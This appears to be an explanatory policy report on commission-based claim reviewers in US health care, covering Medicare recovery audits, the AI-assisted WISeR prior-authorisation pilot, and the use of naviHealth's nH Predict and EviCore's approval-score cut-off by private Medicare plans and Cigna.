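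For each extra percentage point of auditing, Medicare paid about $88,000 in fees per hospital by 2015 and saved $2.08 million, or $24 for every dollar spent. Of that $2.08 million, $232,000 was money the auditors reclaimed and Medicare kept. The other 89% came from deterrence, as hospitals stopped making or billing for some admissions because they expected an audit. Without the settlement, Medicare would have saved $29 for every dollar spent, with 72% of the savings coming from deterrence. Shi estimates that Medicare saved $9.28 billion across all hospitals between 2011 and 2015, though she acknowledges that this extrapolation rests on fairly strong assumptions.

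These totals are uncertain because the estimated fall in all admissions is statistically significant for 2011 to 2013 but not for 2014, 2015 or the five-year average. The evidence for a fall in short stays is stronger.

For every $1,000 that Medicare saved through the audits, hospitals spent between $178 and $218 on administration. Most of this was a one-time increase in 2011, when administrative costs rose by 1.5% for each additional percentage point in the audit rate. Shi attributes the increase partly to software that checks a patient's record against the insurer's rules while staff are deciding whether to admit the patient. If she is right, hospitals spent much of this money on making better decisions and not only on disputing audits. Hospitals that faced more audits were no more likely to close.

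### Did patients suffer?

Fewer admissions could mean that hospitals turned away people who needed care. To test this, Shi used a 2013 rule that barred the auditors from questioning the necessity of any stay that crossed two midnights, counting from the patient's arrival in the emergency department. Someone who arrives at 11 pm passes the second midnight after 25 hours, but someone who arrives at 1 am has to stay for 47 hours. An auditor is therefore more likely to be able to challenge the later patient's stay, for a reason that has little to do with the patient's health.

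Shi compared Medicare patients in Florida who arrived in the three hours before midnight with those who arrived in the three hours after it. Once the rule took effect, hospitals became 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit the later group. Among moderately ill patients, the drop was up to 5 points, or about a quarter. Yet patients in the later group were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days, even in the groups where admissions fell most.

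This is reassuring, but the patients who missed out on admission were mostly placed under observation, meaning the hospital monitored them without formally admitting them. The share under observation rose by the same 0.7 points, while the share sent home did not change. The Florida result therefore mainly shows that observing these patients instead of admitting them did not lead them to return to hospital more often. It provides little evidence about the effects of refusing care altogether. Medicare also pays for observation, as outpatient care, so it does not save the full amount that a hospital loses in inpatient revenue. Observation stays were rising more widely in these years, and *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* names the audits as a likely influence on its own results.

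Return visits are also a limited measure of health. The Florida records don't show deaths, or whether a patient was in pain or recovered more slowly at home. Shi looked at deaths in national Medicare data and found no increase among emergency patients, but she calls that result only suggestive because those data count emergency visits unreliably.

### How far this supports paying by results

The argument for paying auditors a commission starts with hospitals' own incentive to bill. Companies processed over 1.1 billion claims for Medicare in fiscal year 2023. They must pay claims with no apparent problem within 30 days, and they read the records behind very few. A commission gives auditors a reason to look for the errors that get through, whereas auditors on a fixed fee might read as few records as their contract allowed.

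Shi's results make a strong case for auditing hospitals, but a weaker one for paying auditors by commission. All four firms worked on commission, so she could compare more auditing with less, but not commission with a fixed fee. Shi suggests that differences in the fee rate could explain why some firms audited more, but the rates in the firms' bids were not public. She also points to the firms' backgrounds. The firm in the Northeast, mainly a debt collector, audited more than twice as large a share of admissions as the health data company in the South.

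Shi found that most of the savings came from hospitals changing their behaviour, but the commission doesn't reward the firms for that either. An auditor loses income when a hospital stops making mistakes. The threat of a penalty persuades hospitals to improve only if they can avoid it by making better decisions, so the auditors must have been at least somewhat predictable. That is some evidence that they were not denying claims at random, although hospitals could also have learned to avoid whatever the auditors tended to penalise, whether or not it was wasteful.

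Shi did not set out to measure how many of the denials were wrongful. Her return of $24 to $29 counts only the auditors' fees as a cost to the government and omits the cost of the judges and staff who handled the appeals. Including that cost would lower the return, but only an extremely high cost would eliminate it.

### The programme in 2026

Medicare paused the hospital audits in 2014 after complaints from the industry, and when they resumed in late 2015 the auditors had much less freedom. In June 2026, MedPAC described a programme with four regional auditors and a fifth for medical equipment, home health care and hospices, all still working for contingency fees. CMS now specifies the audit topics, and the current ones are narrow, including excessive numbers of hip braces and missing billing codes for surgical assistants. These topics leave far less room for judgement than the question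 of whether a patient needed a hospital bed.

The auditors identified $227.8 million in savings in fiscal year 2024. This is close to the $220.7 million returned to the trust funds in 2022, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Either amount is under 1% of the $34 billion that KFF gives for improper payments in traditional Medicare in 2026. CMS has extended payment by results to WISeR, where the firms make their decisions before Medicare pays for the treatment.

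## The WISeR pilot: AI firms paid for care that Medicare does not buy

CMS launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot in six states in January 2026 and plans to run it until the end of 2031. Outside firms decide whether Medicare will pay for a treatment, and they earn a share of what Medicare does not spend. They often decide before the treatment takes place, so a refusal can leave a patient without care as well as a hospital without payment.

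Private Medicare plans often require prior authorisation, which means a doctor must get approval before the insurer will pay for a treatment. Traditional Medicare rarely required it before 2026. CMS hopes that tools the private plans already use, including AI, will also reduce unnecessary treatment in the traditional programme.

### Services and firms

Many of the public documents about the pilot come from a lawsuit that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, filed against CMS in March 2026. The EFF published about 1,000 pages of records in September. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) summarises them for the group.

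The pilot covers 13 services in its first year, including epidural steroid injections, electrical nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, and skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover wounds that heal badly. CMS picked services that it considers prone to waste or fraud and that already had published coverage rules. It left out emergency care and treatments that would be risky to delay, according to the firm Innovaccer's slides in the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026). In a June 2025 planning document, however, CMS considered adding more urgent services in later years, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances.

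Skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the chosen services. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* predicts only a modest effect in the first year, partly because most of the growth in that spending comes from rising prices, which prior authorisation does not directly affect.

CMS received applications from 66 companies and gave one state to each of the six it chose, as WEDI (2025), a trade group for health data, reported:

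| State | Firm |
|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter |
| New Jersey | Genzeon |
| Ohio | Innovaccer |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health |
| Texas | Cohere Health |
| Washington | Virtix Health |

The pilot, which CMS calls voluntary, is voluntary only for the six firms, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out. A doctor in one of these states can ask the firm for approval first, or can treat the patient and have the same firm review the claim and decide on it before Medicare pays.

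### One request, step by step

Suppose a doctor in Ohio wants to give a patient an epidural steroid injection. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), she sends a request and the patient's records either directly to Innovaccer or to the company that processes Medicare claims in her region, which forwards them to Innovaccer. The claims processor's system also has to generate a tracking number for the request, which can take 24 to 36 hours.

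Innovaccer checks that the patient and the service fall within the pilot. If they don't, or if essential details are missing, it dismisses the request without considering whether the patient needs the treatment, and earns nothing from the dismissal.

Software and staff then compare the records with Medicare's coverage rules. Innovaccer told Ohio doctors that it uses several AI tools and that its AI looks for specific information in the charts they submit. Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* describes a process in which most requests with the right documents get quick approval, often the same day, and the firm's physicians read the charts that need more review. Outsiders know little else about how these systems work. EFF asked CMS for any tests of their accuracy or bias, and Cohen writes that important questions about the systems remain.

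Before the firm refuses a request, one of its licensed clinicians must review it and confirm that it doesn't meet Medicare's rules. The guide doesn't require this review for approvals, so software can in principle approve a request alone. Requiring the review for refusals protects patients, although the clinician works for the firm that will earn the fee.

CMS expects the firm to answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. An approval lasts 120 days. If the firm refuses, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes, and can ask to discuss it with one of the firm's clinicians who specialises in the condition. She can also treat the patient anyway and submit a claim, which the claims processor will deny, and then go through Medicare's usual appeals. The firm doesn't decide those appeals, but the doctor has to provide the treatment before she knows whether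 Medicare will pay for it.

If she never asks for approval, the claims processor suspends her claim and Innovaccer writes to request the records. She has 45 days to send them, and Innovaccer says it no longer accepts records by post. If nothing arrives, the claims processor denies the claim. Innovaccer also says it gets a lot of returned mail, so some doctors and hospitals may lose payment because they never saw the letter. Some British claimants lost tax credits in a similar way. The guide does not make clear whether Innovaccer earns a fee when a claim is denied for missing records.

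### The payment formula

The participant guide sets the firms' share of the savings at 25% for every service and every state. Published accounts often give a lower figure, such as the "up to 20%" that Courthouse News quotes from EFF. These accounts may describe earlier terms, since CMS amended the payment method in December 2025.

For a refused request, the fee is

regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

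The regional benchmark is an estimate of what Medicare would have paid. To calculate it, CMS averages the previous twelve months of paid claims for the service in the state, after adjusting them to current prices and subtracting the patient's contribution. The average covers the whole visit, including most other items billed for the same day. For a claim reviewed after treatment, CMS uses the actual amount of the denied claim instead.

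The discount is the share of claims for that service in that state that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS subtracts it because Medicare would have denied some of the refused claims even without the pilot.

The quality multiplier depends on the share of available points the firm earns for measures such as timeliness and accuracy. A firm that scores 85% or more gets the full fee, one that scores 60% to 84% gets 95% of it, and one that scores lower gets 90%.

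As an invented example, take a benchmark of $4,000, a discount of 5% and a top quality score:

4,000 × 0.95 × 0.25 × 1.00 = $950.

With the worst possible score, the fee would be $855, so being slow and inaccurate would cost the firm $95 per refusal. CMS has harsher sanctions outside the formula, including withholding payment and removing the firm from the pilot, but they are not automatic.

The discount also removes less than it appears to. Suppose Medicare used to deny 5 claims in every 100, and the firm now refuses 20. The formula takes 5% off each of the 20 fees, so Medicare pays the equivalent of 19 full fees for 15 additional refusals. CMS also counts the full benchmark as saved, without subtracting the cost of any treatment the patient may have instead.

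### Which refusals pay

The firm's final earnings depend on what the doctor does next. The table continues the example under the guide's rules and excludes the cost of the reviews.

| After the firm refuses | The firm earns |
|---|---|
| The doctor gives up | $950 |
| The doctor asks again within 120 days and the firm approves | nothing |
| The doctor asks again within 120 days and the firm refuses again | $950 |
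| The doctor asks again after 120 days and the firm approves | $950 |
| The doctor asks again after 120 days and the firm refuses again | $1,900 |
| The doctor treats the patient anyway and wins an appeal | nothing, after the clawback |

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a short defence of the pay design, lists paying the firm only once for each patient and service among the safeguards. CMS argues that because the firm bears the cost of every further review, it has a reason to get the first decision right. That argument is reasonable for requests that are likely to be resubmitted, but much weaker when the doctor gives up, because the firm then gets the full fee for a single review.

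The firm can also be paid more than once for the same patient, because the guide counts a request as new if it arrives more than 120 days after the first decision or comes from a different doctor. The firm appears to keep its first fee if it approves a request after the 120 days have passed. Medicare has then paid for a saving even though the care was only delayed.

A doctor who resubmits within 120 days is asking the firm to give up $950. Concentrix had the same conflict of interest when it reconsidered its own decisions. An independent appeal avoids this conflict, but is harder to get under WISeR than in the earlier cases. Tax credit claimants could challenge a decision without spending anything, and hospitals facing recovery auditors had already treated the patient. Under WISeR, someone has to provide the refused treatment before there is a claim to appeal. Few doctors are likely to take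 that risk with an expensive implant, so the clawback probably applies to only a small share of wrongful refusals. The earlier calculation showed that a clawback with no further penalty does little when it applies so rarely.

CMS can also advance the firms half of a quarter's expected fees soon after the quarter ends, before the deadline for resubmissions and with no quality adjustment. It settles the rest at least 120 days after the quarter. By contrast, CMS now makes recovery auditors wait for their fee until the second stage of appeal is over.

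Doctors can leave the process if they make at least 10 requests in the assessment period and at least 90% are approved, a threshold that the firm can lower but not raise. The National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026) reported that exemptions would start in Washington on 6 July, with the other states following quarter by quarter. The firm decides the requests that determine whether a doctor qualifies, and it earns nothing from exempt doctors. However, it loses little by exempting them, because at a 90% approval rate and $950 per refusal, each request brings in at most $95 on average, and the firm has to pay for the review from that.

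### Late answers

Delay is the best documented problem. The claims processors' regular status reports to CMS from the first few months show that firms missed the three-day limit for a significant number of requests. One request had waited 83 days. Washington State's hospital association said that procedures which used to happen within two weeks were taking four to eight weeks, according to an April letter from the Office of Sen. Cantwell (2026).

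Virtix admitted that it had been slow at first and blamed an unexpectedly high number of requests, The Spokesman-Review reported in March. It also published figures showing that its average response time had fallen from a peak of 8.97 days to 0.51 days by the eleventh week, in mid-March.

In July, news emerged that CMS had ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan, according to *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), an alert from the law firm Parker Poe, reports that CMS issued the order after finding that Virtix had missed the 72-hour limit for both prior authorisation and pre-payment reviews. CMS has sent such an order or a request for information to four of the six firms, and EFF's collection includes the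 letters and the firms' replies.

Virtix's average and CMS's finding can both be accurate. If a firm answers 94% of requests immediately and takes eight and a half days to answer the other 6%, its average is 0.51 days. The firm may also have slowed down again after March, or its average may leave out the reviews before payment. The hospitals measured how long patients waited, which includes the time spent on resubmissions and on finding a new surgery date.

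Cantwell's letter claims that the pay design rewards contractors for "delaying or denying care". The formula doesn't reward delay directly, because a firm earns money from a request only when it refuses it, and slow answers lower its quality score. But a firm can still save money by hiring too few reviewers, and the formula limits the penalty for this to a tenth of its fees. Concentrix had a similar reason to spend too little on its call centre.

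### Unfinished software

CMS launched the pilot only six months after announcing it. About a month before the start, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software would lack some functions and that it had not fully tested the rest. It cited changing requirements, unclear governance and too little time for testing with doctors. CMS kept to its date. Innovaccer then said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, and called this "the only path available". Some features were still incomplete in April.

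CMS had said in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that firms without a working online portal would face payment penalties or other consequences. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the Ohio portal did not work for months.

This technical failure went against the firm's financial interest, since the firm earns nothing from approvals. It could still harm patients, because even an automatic approval doesn't help a patient until the doctor receives it. In a March survey about Innovaccer, Ohio doctors described patients in severe pain who had waited weeks for an answer. One had seen three patients cry at the bedside while they waited to hear about a procedure to repair a broken vertebra.

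Another doctor had waited more than a month and a half for a tracking number. Either side could have been at fault, because the claims processor's system generates those numbers but the AI firm has to send it the details of any request that comes in directly. OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) describes a doctor whose request Virtix approved, but the company that pays Medicare claims in the state then denied the claim. The doctor experienced this as another refusal under WISeR, though Virtix would have earned no fee for its decision.

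### How often the firms refuse

The available approval rates differ widely.

| State and firm | Requests approved | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, Virtix | fewer than it refused | January to March 2026 |
| Texas, Cohere Health | 62% on the first decision | early data |
| Ohio, Innovaccer | about 80% | May to August 2026 |

EFF found the Washington result in a status report dated 30 March, which showed that two of the firms had together refused more than 20,000 requests in three months. The National Law Review reported the Texas figure. The Ohio figure comes from Innovaccer itself, which had logged 45,000 cases since May. It said it had dismissed about 22% of cases and was waiting for records in another 15%, so the 80% must be a share of the cases it had decided. That would mean it had approved about 22,700 cases and refused about 5,700. Its figure may also include resubmissions and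 reviews before payment, which would make it hard to compare with the others.

These rates don't measure how many refusals were wrongful. A firm that refuses half of its requests could be right in every refusal if doctors often propose treatment that Medicare doesn't cover, and CMS chose these services because it suspected that they do. Virtix says it usually refuses a request because the documents do not yet fully meet Medicare's criteria. Some of those files will have been incomplete, but in others the software or the reviewer may have missed evidence that was there. Innovaccer told the Ohio doctors that it was finding better tools for turning scanned pages into text, which suggests that its earlier tools could cause such mistakes.

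The firm earns a fee if the clinician misses such a mistake and the doctor gives up, so it has little financial reason to look for one.

There is limited evidence of wrongful refusals. Hospitals surveyed by the Washington State Hospital Association said that refusals were often inconsistent with clinical criteria and lacked a clear explanation, according to a report from the Office of Sen. Cantwell. In July, the Health Care Compliance Association's trade newsletter, *Report on Medicare Compliance* (2026), reported similar complaints from hospitals that found the decisions unpredictable. Hospitals lose money when a firm refuses a request, so they are not neutral. But inconsistency is fairly easy to check by comparing decisions on files with the same relevant facts.

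The Seattle Times also interviewed patients. One had lost a treatment that let him walk without pain, and another said it had taken more than two months to overturn an incorrect refusal. These cases show that the firm can make serious mistakes, but they don't show how often it does.

### Does the fee change the decisions?

CMS's main defence is that the pilot does not change Medicare's coverage rules. The firms have to apply the existing criteria, a clinician has to confirm every refusal, and doctors and patients keep their rights of appeal. CMS also says it will regularly audit the firms' decisions. The audits could be the most useful of these safeguards because they can catch wrongful refusals that nobody challenged. But a firm that does badly in the audits still receives at least 90% of its fees under the formula, so the audits will have little effect unless CMS is willing to impose its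 harsher sanctions. CMS has required corrective action from Virtix, but that concerned speed.

GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, is a good reply to the argument that the rules have not changed. The pilot moves the decision from the claims processors, which Medicare pays according to the cost of their reviews, to firms that earn money by reducing spending. The claims processors still issue payments and denials, but they have to follow the firms' decisions. GAO concluded that the new decision-makers, their technology and their pay could affect which claims succeed even under the same rules. The legal question was about potential effects, and GAO wrote that the actual effect on decisions was unclear.

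The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, warned CMS in July 2025 that paying reviewers by how much care they deny created a clear risk of wrongful denials. The pay design is also unusual. Laws on prior authorisation generally restrict paying reviewers based on what they decide, according to *CMS Payment Model Navigator*, a law firm's guide.

The difference between the states is the best evidence against the simplest version of this criticism. All six firms work for the same 25%, yet Innovaccer says it approves about four in five of the requests it decides, while Virtix at first refused more than it approved. The percentage alone can't explain that gap. The firms may have received different requests, interpreted the rules differently or had different software problems. Innovaccer's decision to approve everything at the start also looks odd for a firm trying to refuse as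 much as possible. However, it may have been unable to review requests properly, and it could not refuse any without a clinician's review.

The fee could still be raising refusals in all six states. Innovaccer might approve 90% if it earned a fixed fee, and Virtix might still approve far fewer. As with the recovery auditors, none of the firms works for a fixed fee, so comparing them can't show whether the commission raises refusals. A better comparison would give the same files to reviewers at the claims processors, who apply the same coverage rules but earn no commission. CMS has contracted for an evaluation of the pilot, which could include such a test.

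The fee formula gives the firms an incentive to refuse care, and there are credible reports of individual wrongful refusals, but nobody has yet published evidence that the fee caused them.

### The fight in Congress

GAO's decision answered a question from four senators about the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect and gives Congress 60 days to reject them through a special procedure. CMS had announced the pilot in a July 2025 notice but had not submitted the notice to Congress. The health department, which includes CMS, argued that the notice was only guidance and that a voluntary model could not affect anyone's rights without their agreement. GAO rejected both arguments on 12 May 2026, noting that doctors in the six states have no real choice about taking part.

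GAO's decision made a vote in Congress possible, but it did not stop the pilot. When an agency has not submitted a rule, Congress treats the date of GAO's opinion as the date of submission (The Regulatory Review, *Getting the Most Out of the Congressional Review Act*, 2026). The 60 days therefore began ten months after CMS published the notice. Senate Democrats introduced a resolution to repeal the notice on 20 May (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026), and Representative Greg Landsman introduced one in the House (U.S. House of Representatives, *WISeR CRA Resolution*, 2026). If Congress enacts such a resolution, the notice loses its legal force.

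Opponents have also tried to end the pilot's federal funding. The House Appropriations Committee voted unanimously to amend a spending bill to ban federal spending on WISeR. Andy Harris, a Republican congressman and former physician, helped to win support from both parties. HEALTH CARE un-covered, which opposes the pilot, thought the amendment was unlikely to survive into the final bill. Separately, more than 60 members of Congress asked CMS to commit to winding the pilot down by the end of 2026, and it was still running in September.

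## Cut-off software in private Medicare plans: naviHealth and EviCore

By 2023, more than half of the people eligible for Medicare had joined Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer runs the benefit. The government pays the insurer a fixed sum for each member to cover their care. The insurer can use whatever it doesn't spend on care for running costs, extra benefits and profit, so it gains from each treatment it refuses. It keeps all of these savings, while the firms in WISeR earn only a share.

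The savings are especially large for care after a hospital stay. People recovering from a fall or a stroke may need a few weeks in a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and physiotherapy. In 2022 the average stay cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, compared with about $1,907 for 30 days of home visits, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Private plans negotiate their own prices, but the difference is probably similar for them.

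Plans also have reasons not to refuse too much care. They have to pay if a patient gets worse and returns to hospital, and reversals by Medicare's independent reviewer can lower the star rating that people use to choose a plan. Less care is also not always worse for patients. Some studies, mostly using data from 2018 or earlier, found that Medicare Advantage patients received less care after leaving hospital and did as well or better.

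Insurers often hire another firm to make these decisions. The firm's contract may give it part of the savings, or the insurer's parent company may own the firm.

### How nH Predict estimates a stay

naviHealth manages care after hospital for several insurers. Humana hired it in 2017. In May 2020 Optum, a sister company of UnitedHealthcare, bought it for roughly $2.5 billion, the price given in HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Since then, any money naviHealth saves UnitedHealthcare has stayed within the same group, so naviHealth doesn't need a commission to share the insurer's interest.

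naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. In one case obtained by the Senate subcommittee, the software estimated 16.6 days, based on "similar patients", for someone who entered a skilled nursing facility on 3 June 2019. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused further coverage on day 17.

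An estimate like this can be right on average and still be wrong for most individuals. Suppose three similar patients need 10, 17 and 24 days of care, and the software correctly predicts an average of 17. If the insurer stops paying for everyone at day 17, the third patient loses a week of needed care. The first patient still goes home after 10 days, so the insurer has no extra spending on her to offset what it saves on the third. Treating the estimate as a ceiling therefore saves the insurer money even if the estimate is unbiased.

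### How closely staff had to follow the estimate

Notes in a January 2022 presentation about naviHealth described a care coordinator completing nH Predict while the patient was still in hospital, "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement". UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that the software decided admissions. Care coordinators and medical directors took part in decisions to send patients the notice that ends their coverage. UnitedHealthcare has told a court that thousands of its current and former employees were involved in those decisions.

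Staff took part in the process, but how free they were to disagree with the software is disputed. In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news site, reported that UnitedHealth had pressed employees to follow the algorithm. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, and says that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to a coordinator's average, she could offset one long stay with several shorter ones, but she would still be under pressure to end somebody's care early.

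A naviHealth spokesperson told CBS News that the software does not make coverage decisions (*UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*). He called it a guide that helps UnitedHealthcare tell providers what care a patient may need, and said decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

Both accounts could be true. A doctor may formally apply Medicare's criteria to every case, while a coordinator with a 1% target rarely recommends a longer stay. If the documents are as described, the target is fairly strong evidence of pressure to follow the software, but we can't tell from it how many patients lost care they needed.

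### Refusals before and after naviHealth took over

The subcommittee collected figures from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. They cover requests for prior authorisation to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities, to rehabilitation facilities with more intensive therapy, and to long-term acute care hospitals for people who remain critically ill. UnitedHealthcare's refusals rose sharply:

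| Share of all requests that UnitedHealthcare initially refused | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |
| All three kinds of facility | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |

The rate for the three kinds of facility together rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021. The subcommittee found no sign that members had become less likely to need this care.

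UnitedHealthcare announced in March 2021 that it was moving the work to naviHealth, and 2022 was the first full year of the new arrangement. The timing suggests that naviHealth contributed to the increase. The figures are weaker evidence against nH Predict itself, partly because of what UnitedHealthcare has since said in a lawsuit over the tool. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the company says it began using nH Predict in July 2019, well before the steepest rise. It also filed a declaration that naviHealth does not use the software for rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals, where refusals also increased.

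The table also counts refusals to admit a patient, while the best-known complaints about nH Predict are about payments that stopped partway through a stay. STAT reported that the software also influenced admissions, which UnitedHealthcare denies.

Another UnitedHealthcare system is more directly linked to higher refusals. In early 2021 the company tested a model that approved some requests automatically and set others aside for staff. Minutes of an April meeting recorded faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate". According to the minutes, the increase was due to evidence against requests that the original reviews had missed. If so, at least some of the extra refusals were correct. A committee tentatively approved the model in May. Managers therefore knew that clinicians refused more requests when they used the model, though the minutes don't establish that managers wanted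 it for that reason.

In emails from December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees discussed using machine learning to predict which refusals patients were likely to appeal. The emails describe a proposal rather than a working system, and one stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier. But software trained on appeals would mostly help patients who were likely to appeal, and would not correct mistakes about patients who would give up.

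### CVS and Humana

The clearest evidence of a financial motive comes from CVS. It calculated that denying requests for inpatient facilities had saved more than $660 million in 2018. When it tested a predictive model, it found that a version built to "Maximize Approvals" threatened profits by approving too many requests. By March 2022 it had put aside a plan to require prior authorisation less often, because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

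CVS's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay remained fairly stable from 2019 to 2022, but the number of requests it reviewed grew by 57.5%, while its membership rose by roughly 40%. An insurer that reviews more requests can refuse more care without refusing a larger share of requests.

Humana's refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed how expensive these hospitals were. This comparison exaggerates any effect of the training, because Humana had relaxed its requirements during the pandemic. Its rate in 2022 was only 7% higher than in 2019. The subcommittee had no evidence of how much Humana used automation to refuse requests.

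None of these figures measures wrongful refusals. The best estimate comes from a 2022 review by the health department's Inspector General of a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in 2019. The reviewers found that 13% of the refused prior authorisation requests met Medicare's rules, and that care after hospital was among the areas where such mistakes were most likely. Because they drew a sample, the result doesn't depend on which patients chose to appeal. But it covers the whole industry and dates from before naviHealth took over UnitedHealthcare's requests.

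More recently, federal investigators found that insurers reversed 97% of appealed refusals that naviHealth had processed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, compared with about 95% for skilled nursing stays generally. Like Concentrix's 90%, these percentages cover only decisions that people appealed. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care* describes how recent Inspector General reports on care after a hospital stay also led two senators to demand records from all three insurers.

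### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His family and that of another member, Dale Tetzloff, sued in November 2023. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors and that the software has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and only about 0.2% of members appeal, according to the complaint.

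Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but he let two claims based on the insurance contract proceed. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the court must decide whether the company kept that promise. The families could therefore win without proving that the refusals were medically wrong. In their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026), they argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review process they had bought.

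In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealthcare to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also disclose the savings it expected on care after hospital stays and how it evaluated and paid the staff who made recommendations. It doesn't have to disclose the source code or the data. The court did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, the central factual dispute.

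The case is still some way from trial. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), a judge allowed UnitedHealthcare to amend its answer on 1 September and gave the families until 14 October to name their experts. The company wanted to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over a price that a regulator has accepted. Humana faces a similar suit over the same software, and Cigna faces one over a different program, PxDx.

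### EviCore's adjustable cut-off

Cigna also owns EviCore, which decides prior authorisation requests for plans covering more than 100 million people, many of them customers of Cigna's competitors. EviCore specialises in expensive services such as scans, heart tests and cancer treatment. In October 2024 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described software that some EviCore insiders called "the dial".

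The software uses the information a doctor's office enters to estimate the chance that a request will be approved. If that chance reaches a cut-off, the software approves the request immediately. Otherwise, it sends the request to nurses and doctors, who compare it with EviCore's medical guidelines. The software cannot refuse a request, and only a doctor can issue the final refusal. Five former employees said that EviCore could raise the cut-off, for example from 75% to 95%, when it wanted more refusals.

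The ten requests below are invented. The example assumes the scores are accurate, so reviewers would refuse half of the requests that score 50% and one in five of those that score 80%.

| Request | Estimated chance of approval | Result with a cut-off of 75% | Result with a cut-off of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | approved by software | approved by software |
| B | 96% | approved by software | approved by software |
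| C | 90% | approved by software | approved by a reviewer |
| D | 85% | approved by software | approved by a reviewer |
| E | 85% | approved by software | approved by a reviewer |
| F | 80% | approved by software | **refused** |
| G | 80% | approved by software | approved by a reviewer |
| H | 80% | approved by software | approved by a reviewer |
| I | 50% | approved by a reviewer | approved by a reviewer |
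| J | 50% | **refused** | **refused** |

Raising the cut-off increases reviews from two to eight and refusals from one to two. The guidelines and reviewers are the same in both columns. The scores of requests C to H imply one refusal among the six, but which one is a matter of luck.

That refusal isn't necessarily wrongful. Request F may never have met the guidelines, in which case the lower cut-off would have let through a treatment the insurer shouldn't have paid for. Or the doctor may have forgotten to attach a test result. EviCore says missing information is its most common reason for refusing.

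Reviewers also make mistakes, and reading more requests gives them more chances to do so. Suppose they wrongly refuse 5% of the requests they read. Among 1,000 requests with the same mix of scores, they would read 200 at the lower cut-off and wrongly refuse 10, while at the higher cut-off they would read 800 and wrongly refuse 40. Wrongful refusals would quadruple, although total refusals would only double, from 100 to 200. The 5% is invented, but some errors seem likely at the pace described by Gail Miller, a doctor who joined EviCore in 2018. She said her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, often on requests outside her specialty.

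It can also be hard to tell which refusals are mistakes. EviCore twice refused a heart catheter examination for Little John Cupp, an Ohio man insured through his employer. He later died of cardiac arrest. Of the four cardiology experts ProPublica asked about his case, three thought the examination was appropriate and one would not have recommended it.

### EviCore's reply

Cigna, answering for EviCore, said it uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care and reduce the administrative burden on providers". EviCore says its decisions depend solely on its guidelines, which it applies the same way for every client. These statements are compatible with most of what the former employees described. Software that can only approve requests still affects the number of refusals, because it determines how many requests a reviewer sees.

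More seriously, former employees said that EviCore sometimes raised the cut-off without telling the client, when savings were too low to justify the contract. They also said that EviCore lowered it when doctors or employers complained about refusals. If so, commercial pressure influenced how closely EviCore examined patients' requests. The evidence for these motives is weaker than the evidence that the cut-off was adjustable, because most of these sources were anonymous and ProPublica did not publish a log of the settings that would confirm when and why they changed.

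Some insurers pay EviCore a flat rate. Others use risk contracts, in which EviCore is responsible for paying the claims. If an insurer normally spends $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore holds the cost below that, it keeps the difference or shares it with the insurer. A former executive said profit margins were far higher on these contracts.

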